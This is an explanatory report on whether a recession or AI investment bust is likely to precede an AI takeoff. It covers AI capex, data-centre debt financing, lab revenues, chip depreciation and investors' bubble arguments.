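# Recession or AI takeoff first? The evidence on an economic crash, AI investment and the pace of AI progress

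## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Companies train and run modern artificial intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of specialised chips, and since 2023 their spending on these chips and the data centres that house them has grown quickly. Part of the money comes from investors who hope for profits years ahead. Some people who expect AI to become powerful enough to remake the economy also expect this funding to run short first. They claim that a recession may well come, and cut speculative AI research, before AI becomes that powerful.

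On this view, much of the demand for AI would not survive a downturn. Established companies add language models to their products to look modern, start-ups spend investors' money before they have found anything customers want, and consumers pay for entertainment out of spare income. If that money disappeared, AI companies could still make a profit, but they would have to focus more on what customers will pay for. Long-term research would suffer, including work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

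Some who hold this view think the setback would delay AGI only slightly. Critics doubt this because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need very large sums for data centres and for skilled people who produce training data. In a crisis, cautious investors might refuse to fund even projects that still made economic sense. People who agree that a crash is likely can therefore still disagree about how long it would delay AGI.

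### Recession, market crash, spending bust and bubble

A recession is a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. For the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* lists the criteria as depth, diffusion and duration, and an extreme reading on one can partly offset a weak reading on another. The committee counted the downturn of early 2020 as a recession, although it lasted only two months, because the drop was so deep and widespread. A recession must also reach beyond a single sector, so even a severe collapse would not qualify if it stayed inside the AI industry.

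Newspapers often use a simpler definition of a recession, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. The committee rejects this definition, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the 2001 recession as one it would have missed. Anyone comparing recession forecasts has to check which definition the forecasters used.

A market crash is a large, fast fall in share prices. A spending bust is a lasting fall in yearly spending on AI chips and data centres. Most of that spending is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run very large cloud data centres.

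These events often happen together, but not always. In October 1987 US share prices lost more than a fifth of their value in one day, but the next US recession, as dated by the NBER committee, didn't begin until July 1990. During 2022 Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds while the company raised its capital expenditure from about $19 billion to about $32 billion. Investment can also collapse in one industry while the wider economy keeps growing. US oil and gas producers cut their drilling budgets sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the oil price fell, but the next US recession didn't come until 2020.

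A bubble exists when prices are well above what later earnings can justify on reasonable expectations. If investors pay 25 times yearly earnings, shares worth $1 trillion need about $40 billion a year in profit to support them. This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about which expectations are reasonable, and someone who expects AI to remake the economy will accept prices that look absurd to someone who does not. People who suspect a bubble in AI sometimes point to cryptocurrencies, where speculation has supported trillions of dollars of market value. This shows how large a speculative market can grow, but cryptocurrency is an extreme case because speculation accounts for nearly all of its use.

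### Transformative AI and takeoff

Writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version lists conditions, any one of which is enough:

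- AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition itself.

Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than AGI. An AI that lacked many human abilities would still count if it sped up science enough.

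AI takeoff is a period of rapidly accelerating AI capability. Most people who expect a takeoff think it will come once AI does much of the work of AI research, because better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI. The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, a set of forecasts about the arrival of superhuman AI, starts from a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. A later model from the same project, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), covers the period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It places the automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did.

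The length of a takeoff depends on where one starts measuring. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 50% chance that this takes under three years, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. When the same measure covers only the tasks of AI research, the chance falls to about 30%. This is because the author expects AI to automate its own field first, so AI research would already be speeding up by the time AI could readily do 20% of the wider economy's tasks. Other people expect no takeoff, and think AI might make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down.

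### Four possible orders

A recession or crash and a takeoff could come in several orders:

- A crash comes first, and takeoff follows later.
- Takeoff begins with no crash before it, because revenue or visible progress keeps investors paying.
- AI's own success causes a recession, for example by displacing workers faster than the economy can absorb them.
- Neither happens for a long time.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects the crash to come first. In *Big Tech's Big Bets on the Singularity*, he argues that a decent-sized financial crash within a couple of years is the most likely outcome, almost regardless of whether AGI comes in 2029, 2035 or later. He makes one exception, for the rise of AGI built on decentralised networks, which would have different economics. If he is right, even a confident forecast of early AGI is no reason to rule out a crash. But his forecast of a financial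 crash leaves open whether a recession or a spending bust would follow, and how long any delay to AI would last.

### Why recession and takeoff could overlap

There is a good argument against dating powerful AI by its effect on growth, as many writers do, for instance by the first year in which world output doubles. Any faster growth that AI caused would lag behind its capabilities, because companies have to design and test new products and then build factories to make them, often while competing with incumbents who have already paid for their factories. The first very capable systems might also cost too much to replace ordinary workers. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run could not do much for the economy as a whole, but it could still transform a research programme or a political struggle. And governments or companies might keep their best systems to themselves.

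In a loose historical parallel, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth picked up strongly only around 1850. One parallel is weak evidence, and the order could also be reversed, with weaker AI raising growth for years before any takeoff. Still, because takeoff could come first, ordinary growth figures are poor evidence that it has not begun.

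Measurement is also a problem, because GDP captures little of the growth in AI output. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates US AI production from electricity use, the characteristics of chips and the rental price of computing time. Spending on computing power for AI grew by a little over 140% a year (about 2.4-fold) in 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94% a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. Together, these figures imply that the output of AI models in use grew about 39-fold a year. In GDP, falling prices offset most of this rise in quantity, and official statistics do not fully adjust for the gain in quality.

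That 39-fold figure is based on benchmark tests, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. They do not think mismeasurement of AI is large enough yet to change headline GDP materially. They are concerned about what would happen if AI became a close substitute for human labour. Buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI, the price might stop falling so fast, and growth that had barely shown up in the statistics could appear there suddenly.

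The NBER committee also identifies recessions late, announcing the start of each of the six US recessions since 1980 between 4 and 12 months after it began. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. A takeoff that short could be mostly over while economists were still debating whether a recession had started.

### What AI companies use computing power for

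Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. A modern model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, chips process large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust those values to improve the model's outputs. Developers have found that models generally become more capable when they train on more data with more compute, so progress depends heavily on money for chips. Labs also use compute to test new methods before a large training run and to generate artificial training data. Inference means running a trained model for users, and its cost rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks. An AI system that did AI research would also be a model running at inference, so a takeoff would need compute for that too.

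Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how compute divides among these uses. Korinek and McKelvey assume, on anecdotal evidence, that about half goes to inference and half to research and training. Within the research half, experiments appear to use more compute than the training runs that produce finished models. *R and D vs training compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies at the frontier have many plausible directions to test, while those further behind can copy what has already worked and skip much of the expense.

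### From a shock to slower AI

A crash would delay powerful AI only if four things happened: a shock occurred, the shock cut AI spending, lower spending left the labs with less compute, and less compute slowed the gains in capability. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of happening once the steps before it had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of about 24%. Most of these steps are also matters of degree, since a 10% cut in spending would have very different effects from an 80% cut.

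The shock could come from outside the industry, for example from tariffs, or from inside it, if data centres and models turned out to be worth much less than investors had paid. Debt would largely determine how far the damage spread. Banks and funds that had borrowed heavily to invest in AI could become insolvent and cause others to fail. Investors who had used their own money would be poorer but still solvent, and some of the money leaving AI might go to industries that were short of capital because of the boom.

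A shock might not cut AI spending by much. Hyperscalers can pay for data centres with profits from their other businesses, whereas labs depend more on outside funding and their own sales. The belief that customers get little from AI has also weakened. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that revenue and funding have grown rapidly at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Commitments that large could sustain spending for a while after a crash, or they could leave a lab in serious financial trouble if its funding stopped.

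Spending is also a yearly flow, while compute is a stock that builds up. Suppose a company buys 100 chips in one year, 200 in the next and 100 in the third, and none wear out. Its purchases halve in the third year, yet its stock still grows from 300 to 400, although the stock's growth rate falls from 200% to 33%. Compute also has a lead time, the delay between deciding to invest in it and having it in use, so chips ordered before a crash would keep arriving after it. Labs could also take a larger share of existing compute, since other owners might be glad to rent out their chips in a bust. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half.

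The effect on capability depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a lab whose compute stopped growing would still gain the equivalent of tripling its compute every year. AI 2027 also forecasts a takeoff driven mainly by better software and less by extra training compute. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use most of frontier labs' research compute. If experiments limit the pace of discovery, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and the yearly gain might be smaller than a tripling.

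## What company accounts show about AI spending and revenue

A company's accounts record what it has earned, spent and borrowed, and their notes list much of what it has contracted to spend. These accounts are the most direct evidence of how much money goes into AI and who provides it. This matters because a crash can cut AI spending only if it makes the funders unable or unwilling to keep paying.

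### The size of the build-out

Four hyperscalers and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, plan to spend as much as $828 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, took the figures from the companies' earnings releases and calls:

| Company | Planned capex in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
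| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | Negative |

Not all of this money goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) tracks a slightly different group, with Oracle in place of SpaceX. The group's combined capex was about $97 billion in 2020, had passed $400 billion by 2025, and is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion. At that price, $800 billion would pay for about 20 campuses.

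Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. It can be negative at a very profitable company, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect it to last. A company that pays $100 billion for chips with a five-year life subtracts only $20 billion from its first year's profit, although the whole $100 billion has left its bank account. Alphabet and Meta are two of the most profitable companies in history. Their free cash flow is negative because they chose to invest heavily, and they could reverse it by buying less. Until they do, any further growth in spending has to come from savings, lenders or investors.

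The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. Stanciuc (2026) reported at the end of October, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, that Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. This includes $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion in orders for equipment, energy and other things. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has committed more than $800 billion. A similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion, but it left out Oracle, so commitments have grown by less than the difference between the two totals.

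The $3 trillion combines some orders that fall due within months with some leases that run for 30 years, so it is not a forecast of yearly spending. It also includes Meta's consumer hardware and payments for content at Alphabet and Amazon. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the same count, notes that the total leaves out existing leases and debt. Contracts like these should slow the fall in spending after a crash, but how much depends on their terms. For example, a ten-year contract that the customer can cancel after 90 days protects the supplier for only 90 days.

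### What the labs earn

Much of the new equipment will serve the frontier labs, whose sales are small compared with these sums. Labs usually announce annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion by May 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February.

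Annualised revenue is the current pace of sales projected over a year, so at a fast-growing company it is much higher than the money received. If Anthropic's sales grew at a steady rate over those five months, it took in only about $10 billion in that time. It would take in the full $47 billion over a year if sales stayed at the May level. Sales may well rise further, but customers who pay by use can also leave quickly.

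Anthropic's figure is nearly twice OpenAI's, but the two are not directly comparable because they are three months apart and the labs have counted sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps part of the payment. If it keeps $20 out of $100, the lab can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost or $80 of revenue, and its profit is the same either way. Anthropic has counted such sales in full, while OpenAI's usual figure has included only its own share.

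Both labs spent more than they earned in 2025 and covered the difference with investors' money. Annualised revenue leaves out costs, so it can't show whether that gap is closing. A lab with $10 billion of revenue and $15 billion of costs loses $5 billion, and if both triple, it loses $15 billion. OpenAI's losses could plausibly grow with its revenue in this way, because its compute commitments have risen steeply.

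Adding up AI revenue across companies can also count the same spending twice. When a business pays Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, both Anthropic and Amazon record revenue, but only the first payment comes from an end user of AI.

### From cash to borrowing

Through 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of their capex from operating cash flow. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* reports that the capex of the five largest hyperscalers is on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026, which Van Nieuwerburgh says has not happened before. The shortfall may last. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half that amount in cash.

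The companies turned first to ordinary bonds. Hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of them in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Most of the 2025 bonds run for more than five years, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Long bonds give a company some protection in a crash because it does not have to find new lenders straight away.

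Other money is harder to trace. Chicago Booth's article estimates that hyperscalers have about $520 billion of bonds outstanding and that loans to individual data-centre projects total about $250 billion. It adds roughly $200 billion of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), which is its own estimate because nobody publishes a total. Specialist computing companies have also borrowed about $35 billion against assets such as graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

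A hyperscaler can avoid recording a debt by letting another company borrow and then renting what that company builds. Meta did this with Hyperion, a very large data centre, according to the journalist 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, which draws on Van Nieuwerburgh's research. A separate company borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion, and Meta rents the site under five successive four-year leases. When a lease ends, Meta must either renew it or leave and pay under a guarantee of the site's remaining value. Current accounting rules may nevertheless let Meta keep both obligations off its balance sheet for now. A 10% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners' $3 billion, and any further fall would hurt the lenders.

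Other companies use similar methods. Fortune (2025) reported that hyperscalers were starting to use synthetic leases, which limit the liabilities that appear in their accounts. According to a Columbia Business School article on the same research, such structures let the build-out grow faster than technology companies' own balance sheets would allow, but they also spread the risk and make it harder to see.

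A market crash would limit spending more at companies that rely on borrowing. Meta was able to raise its capex in 2022 while its shares collapsed because it was paying with its own cash. A company that needs new loans every year has less freedom to ignore investors, and a small data-centre developer has almost none.

In a Chicago Booth article, Stefan Hepp ran a stress test in which AI-linked shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion of value. He chose these figures to test the system, not as a forecast. Lenders lost far less than shareholders, about $60 billion to $140 billion. The first of those losses fell mostly on private-credit funds and the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, while banks were better protected. Losses on this scale would still leave fewer people willing to finance new data centres.

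### A circular deal step by step

Circular financing makes the accounts harder still to interpret. In such a deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is a good example, and Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, sets out its history:

1. In September 2023 Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic.
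2. Anthropic bought computing from Amazon's cloud business, so some of the money came back to Amazon as revenue.
3. In November 2024 Amazon committed another $4 billion. Its cloud business became Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner", and Anthropic committed to buy Trainium chips, which Amazon designs.
4. Anthropic raised money at rising prices. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026.
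5. Amazon raised the recorded value of its stake, which reached $60.6 billion by February 2026.

Amazon gained from its sales to Anthropic and from its stake in the company, which was worth more than seven times what Amazon had paid. Amazon valued the stake partly with internal models because Anthropic's shares had no public market price.

A cloud company's sales figures can mislead when it invests in a customer. Suppose it invests $4 billion in a lab, which receives another $1 billion from its own customers and spends all $5 billion on the cloud company's services. The cloud company records $5 billion of sales, but only $1 billion of that money came from the lab's customers. If the investment stops, most of those sales stop too.

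Grogan thinks these loops drove up the labs' valuations, and argued in March 2026 that they were collapsing because free models had caught up with paid ones. Later evidence does not support the second claim. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than five times as high in May 2026 as at the end of 2025, and a loop with Amazon cannot produce sales to other customers. The first claim is also too strong. Anthropic's funding rounds of March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026 raised $46.5 billion in total, almost six times Amazon's whole investment, so most of it must have come from other investors, who were risking their own money, though they may have misjudged the price.

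The better reason to worry about circular deals is that if a lab's sales disappoint, its supplier loses a customer and an investment at the same time. A supplier can take on this risk without paying anything at first. In September 2025 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, could not sell through early 2032. The $6.3 billion deal reassured lenders whose loans to CoreWeave were secured by its chips.

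### How Anthropic financed its build-out

Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic provides the most detailed evidence on whether labs can borrow enough. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so the case tests whether they will lend against revenue that a lab does not yet have.

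About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A company set up for this purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If the payments stop, the lenders can claim the chips as collateral, and Broadcom, which manufactures them, has promised to cover shortfalls on $30 billion of the debt, reportedly up to $29 billion. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment securing it.

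The remaining $4.5 billion has no such promise and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Broadcom's promise is worth at most this difference to lenders, because the protected lenders also have the right to be repaid first. Some investors were still willing to lend the $4.5 billion while relying only on Anthropic and its chips for repayment.

The data centres have separate loans, totalling about $15.2 billion across five sites. At each site, a developer borrows to build, and a company called Fluidstack rents the finished building and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The interest rate on the Lake Mariner debt is 7.75% even with Google's support, so lenders evidently still see considerable risk, perhaps of construction delays.

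These promises make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years would take an average of $6.9 billion a year before interest. That is more than three-quarters of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but about 15% of the May 2026 figure.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for frontier labs through 2028. If the first loans perform well, more lenders should join and later deals should be cheaper.

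This is good evidence about a growing market but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a crash. Epoch AI claims no more than that, since its argument assumes that the labs and the market keep growing. Broadcom backs nearly nine-tenths of the chip debt, and its own credit depends on selling AI chips. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to stop paying, Broadcom would have to cover the debt just as its sales were falling. Chicago Booth compares this with the insurers that guaranteed risky bonds before the 2008 financial crisis and could not pay when many of the bonds failed together.

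Lenders have also become more cautious since the study. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and quotes a data-centre executive who had found it much harder to raise money. Monthly totals vary widely because single deals can be very large, and Anthropic's chip financing alone was larger than the September total. Even so, a fall of 80% is hard to explain by chance alone. Opinion can also change quickly. In the summer, PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for property investors, reported that Arun, a prominent critic of data-centre debt, had become less worried about a wave of loans falling due, because developers had found buyers for a new kind of bond. A few months later, the market for those bonds was in difficulty.

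### How much revenue would pay for the equipment

Whether lenders get their money back depends on what the equipment earns. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simplified condition for AI investment to pay for itself in a given year:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + (cost of capital × invested capital)

The first term on the right spreads the purchase price over the years the equipment lasts. Running costs include electricity, cooling, staff and maintenance. The last term is the return that lenders and shareholders could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. A project that earns less than this leaves them worse off than if they had invested elsewhere, even if its accounts show a profit.

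Suppose companies buy $800 billion of equipment, running it costs $80 billion a year, and investors need a 10% annual return, which is another $80 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, its purchase price works out to $160 billion a year, and the companies need $320 billion in annual revenue to cover all three. If it lasts three years, the purchase price works out to about $267 billion a year, and they need about $427 billion.

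This example treats everything as if it wore out as quickly as a chip. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, about a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on buildings and power supply, which last much longer. Giving that third a life of 20 years lowers both answers:

| Assumption | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment lasts as long as the chips | $320 billion | $427 billion |
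| One-third of the cost lasts 20 years | $280 billion | $351 billion |

The formula slightly overstates the revenue needed because it charges 10% on the full purchase price every year, although the capital still tied up shrinks as the equipment ages. More importantly, though, it covers only one year's purchases, and companies need more revenue as the build-out grows. If they bought another $800 billion of equipment the next year on the same terms, they would need $640 billion a year in the five-year case for as long as both batches were in use.

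Outsiders cannot check whether the condition holds, because the companies rarely report AI revenue separately. The announced revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is far below $320 billion, but hyperscalers also sell AI services to many other customers and use AI to improve their own advertising and software. Some of their spending is also defensive. A cloud company may build capacity mainly to avoid losing existing customers to a rival, and its accounts do not show the revenue it would otherwise have lost.

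### How long chips keep their value

The table shows why people argue about how long chips last. Shortening the assumed life from five years to three adds $107 billion to the revenue needed in the simple case, which is more than the assumed running costs. The assumed life also affects reported profits. On $100 billion of chips, the yearly cost is $20 billion over five years and about $33 billion over three, so a company that assumes the longer life reports about $13 billion more profit in each of the first three years. Large cloud companies have generally assumed that their servers last about five or six years.

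The case for a shorter useful life is that faster chips displace the current ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so where power is scarce, an owner may do better to replace a chip that still works than to keep it running.

But a displaced chip can still earn money. An owner who has already paid for it will keep running it as long as customers pay more than it costs to run. A chip too slow to train the newest model may be adequate for inference on a smaller one, and during a shortage customers will rent almost any chip. The five-year lease on Anthropic's chips suggests that some lenders expect five years of useful work from them, although most of those lenders can rely on Broadcom's promise if they are wrong.

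Demand for computing therefore matters more than a chip's physical age, which makes the payback condition more fragile than the table suggests. The table varies only the life of the equipment, but in a downturn revenue would fall and old chips would lose value at the same time. If several labs stopped paying together, lenders would have to sell their chips into an oversupplied market and would recover little.

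Buildings and power connections should hold their value better. Wang and Chen compare data centres with the optical-fibre networks of the early 2000s. Those networks eventually proved useful, but their first owners had often built them at the wrong time and taken on the wrong debts.

### Testing for a bubble

Wang and Chen do not try to settle the matter with the payback condition alone. They propose five kinds of evidence, which an analyst would collect separately for each part of the industry:

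- **Exposure:** how much of a company's revenue or spending really depends on AI, as opposed to its marketing.
- **Fundamentals:** what its shares would be worth under several scenarios for sales, margins and costs.
- **Price movements:** whether prices have grown in a way typical of past bubbles.
- **Hype:** whether news coverage, share sales and fundraising have grown faster than earnings.
- **Payback:** whether spending on equipment turns into paying customers and then into cash.

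The paper defines "residual exuberance" as the logarithm of the market price minus the logarithm of the value estimated from fundamentals. A share that sells for $150 but that the analyst's model values at $100 has a residual of about 0.41. A high residual may indicate a bubble or something the model has left out, such as products the company has yet to invent. A residual that keeps rising while sales disappoint is more worrying.

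Two of the proposed tests use only price data. One checks whether a price tends to rise faster the higher it already is, a sign of explosive growth. The other checks for growth faster than exponential, with swings that become more frequent as a possible crash approaches. Neither can prove that investors are irrational, because a company's price may reasonably grow explosively when its sales do.

The paper lays out a research design but applies none of these tests to new data. Wang and Chen instead judge the existing evidence as of May 2026 and conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see bubble-like features in highly valued private labs, in companies that sell thin applications built on other people's models, and in speculative data-centre projects. They find more support for the prices of the largest public infrastructure companies, which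 have real sales and high margins. This division of the industry is sensible, but it is a judgement, and the paper gives no estimate of the likelihood or size of a crash.

Wang and Chen's main example of realised revenue is Nvidia, which reported $81.6 billion in a single quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Those sales largely appear as capex in the accounts of Nvidia's customers. They show that companies want chips and can pay for them now, but not that those companies will earn the money back. The sales would fall quickly if customers stopped investing. Wang and Chen acknowledge that buyers may even have ordered more chips than they needed during the shortage.

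### Why the same figures support both readings

Most of the main figures can be read in two ways. An optimist would take $800 billion of yearly capex as evidence that well-informed companies see enough demand to justify it, and would expect early building for a technology that every industry will use. A pessimist would say that spending has outrun sales. High valuations of AI labs can reflect a small chance of enormous profits or a few investors bidding against each other. Long contracts may secure scarce capacity cheaply, or may leave a company paying for data centres it no longer needs.

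More detailed accounts, with separate figures for AI revenue, obligations hidden in leases and the prices of used chips, would narrow the range of reasonable opinion. But the central disagreement is about future demand, which no accounts can record. Even a signed contract doesn't guarantee revenue, because a customer that runs out of money can't pay.

The two sides can accept the same accounts and still disagree because they expect revenue to grow at different rates. Suppose AI services earn $100 billion this year, and the equipment needs $320 billion a year to pay for itself. If revenue grows by 50% a year, it reaches about $338 billion after three years and covers the cost. If it grows by 20% a year, it reaches only about $173 billion, and by then five-year chips are more than halfway through their life. Growth of 20% would be excellent in most industries, but here it would leave lenders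 and shareholders with heavy losses. AI could therefore keep improving and gaining customers and still cause a spending bust if its sales grew more slowly than investors had assumed.

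## What market prices and investors' positions imply

Share and bond prices combine the judgements of many investors with money at stake, including their views on future demand for AI. Share prices are mostly evidence about how likely a crash is. Long-term interest rates are evidence about whether investors expect a takeoff, because a takeoff would change what a safe dollar is worth in thirty years' time. Neither is good evidence about how much a crash would slow AI, since shareholders can lose everything in a company whose research continues under new owners.

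### The case that prices are too high

The US economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings began to suspect a bubble in 2025, when they found a large gap between what the hyperscalers and labs were spending, and planned to spend, and what those companies could plausibly expect to earn. In November 2026 Bernstein told Paul Krugman, in *bubbel trubbel* (2026), that the companies' growing use of debt had since added to his worries. He calls AI "probably a bubble" but also expects it to raise productivity significantly.

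Ruchir Sharma, an investor and chair of Rockefeller International, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that AI shows all four of the excesses he looks for in a bubble: prices that are too high, too many people owning the asset, too much investment and too much debt. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, are all major players in AI. They make up nearly 40% of the index's value and produced about half of its gain in 2026. Private spending on building data centres rose by about 50% in a year, while spending on all other US construction fell by 5%.

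Sharma also distrusts the profits that support these prices. When a government spends more than it collects in taxes, the difference becomes income for others, and much of it ends up as company profits. The US deficit is more than 6% of GDP, and by Sharma's calculation it accounts for over half of corporate profits. The calculation rests on an accounting identity, which is true by definition but doesn't show what would happen to profits if the deficit shrank. Household saving might fall or private investment might rise, replacing some of the lost profit.

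Sharma expects the trouble to start in the bond market. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, so yields rise when bond prices fall. Central banks often raised interest rates before earlier bubbles burst. Sharma thinks bond investors could now have the same effect by demanding higher yields from heavily indebted governments. That would make new data-centre loans more expensive and reduce the present value of distant profits. A profit of $100 in twenty years is worth about $38 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only about $31 at 6%.

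Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, also expects interest rates to end the boom. On 7 October 2026 he called AI a classic bubble close to bursting, as IANS reported in *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026). He added that people cannot spend paper wealth until they sell it, so a wealth tax or any other sudden need for cash could force sales and push prices down.

Share indexes had reached records that week. The Nasdaq 100, made up largely of technology companies, closed at about 31,160 on the day Dalio spoke, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026). By late November it had fallen about 14%, to 26,720, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). The fall fits Dalio's warning, but he had given similar warnings before, and a 14% drop is much smaller than a bubble's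 collapse.

None of these critics expects AI itself to fail. Sharma thinks that most of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups are in danger, but that the few survivors will keep advancing the technology.

### The case from demand

Krugman is unsure whether AI is a bubble, partly because people who understand the technology better than he does, such as the analyst Azeem Azhar, have reasons to think the spending makes sense. The optimists' best argument is that demand has grown faster than for any comparable technology. Sharma himself reports that about 30% of Americans use AI less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, five times the share that used smartphones, the internet or electricity at a similar stage. He also reports that AI companies' revenue is about three times what internet, cloud and mobile-app companies earned in their early years.

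If revenue from AI services doubled every year, it would catch up with the yearly cost of their equipment within about two years, even if it started at less than a third of that cost. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that, so an optimist can assume that growth will slow sharply and still expect the investment to pay off.

The optimistic case doesn't require AGI either. *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who expects generative AI to change how advertising, search, software and social networks work. The largest spenders already earn their money in those businesses. Evans also compared AI spending with the oil and gas industry's roughly $600 billion a year. AI companies plan to spend more than that in 2026, so the comparison is less reassuring than when he made it.

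Prices also looked less extreme than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the price-earnings ratio (share price divided by yearly earnings per share) of big technology companies had fallen since about October 2025 to its lowest level since the pandemic. The information technology sector's ratio had been about twice as high at the dot-com peak as at its recent peak in late 2024. However, share prices rose to new records after March, and a chip company's shares could turn out to have been expensive if its customers cut their capex.

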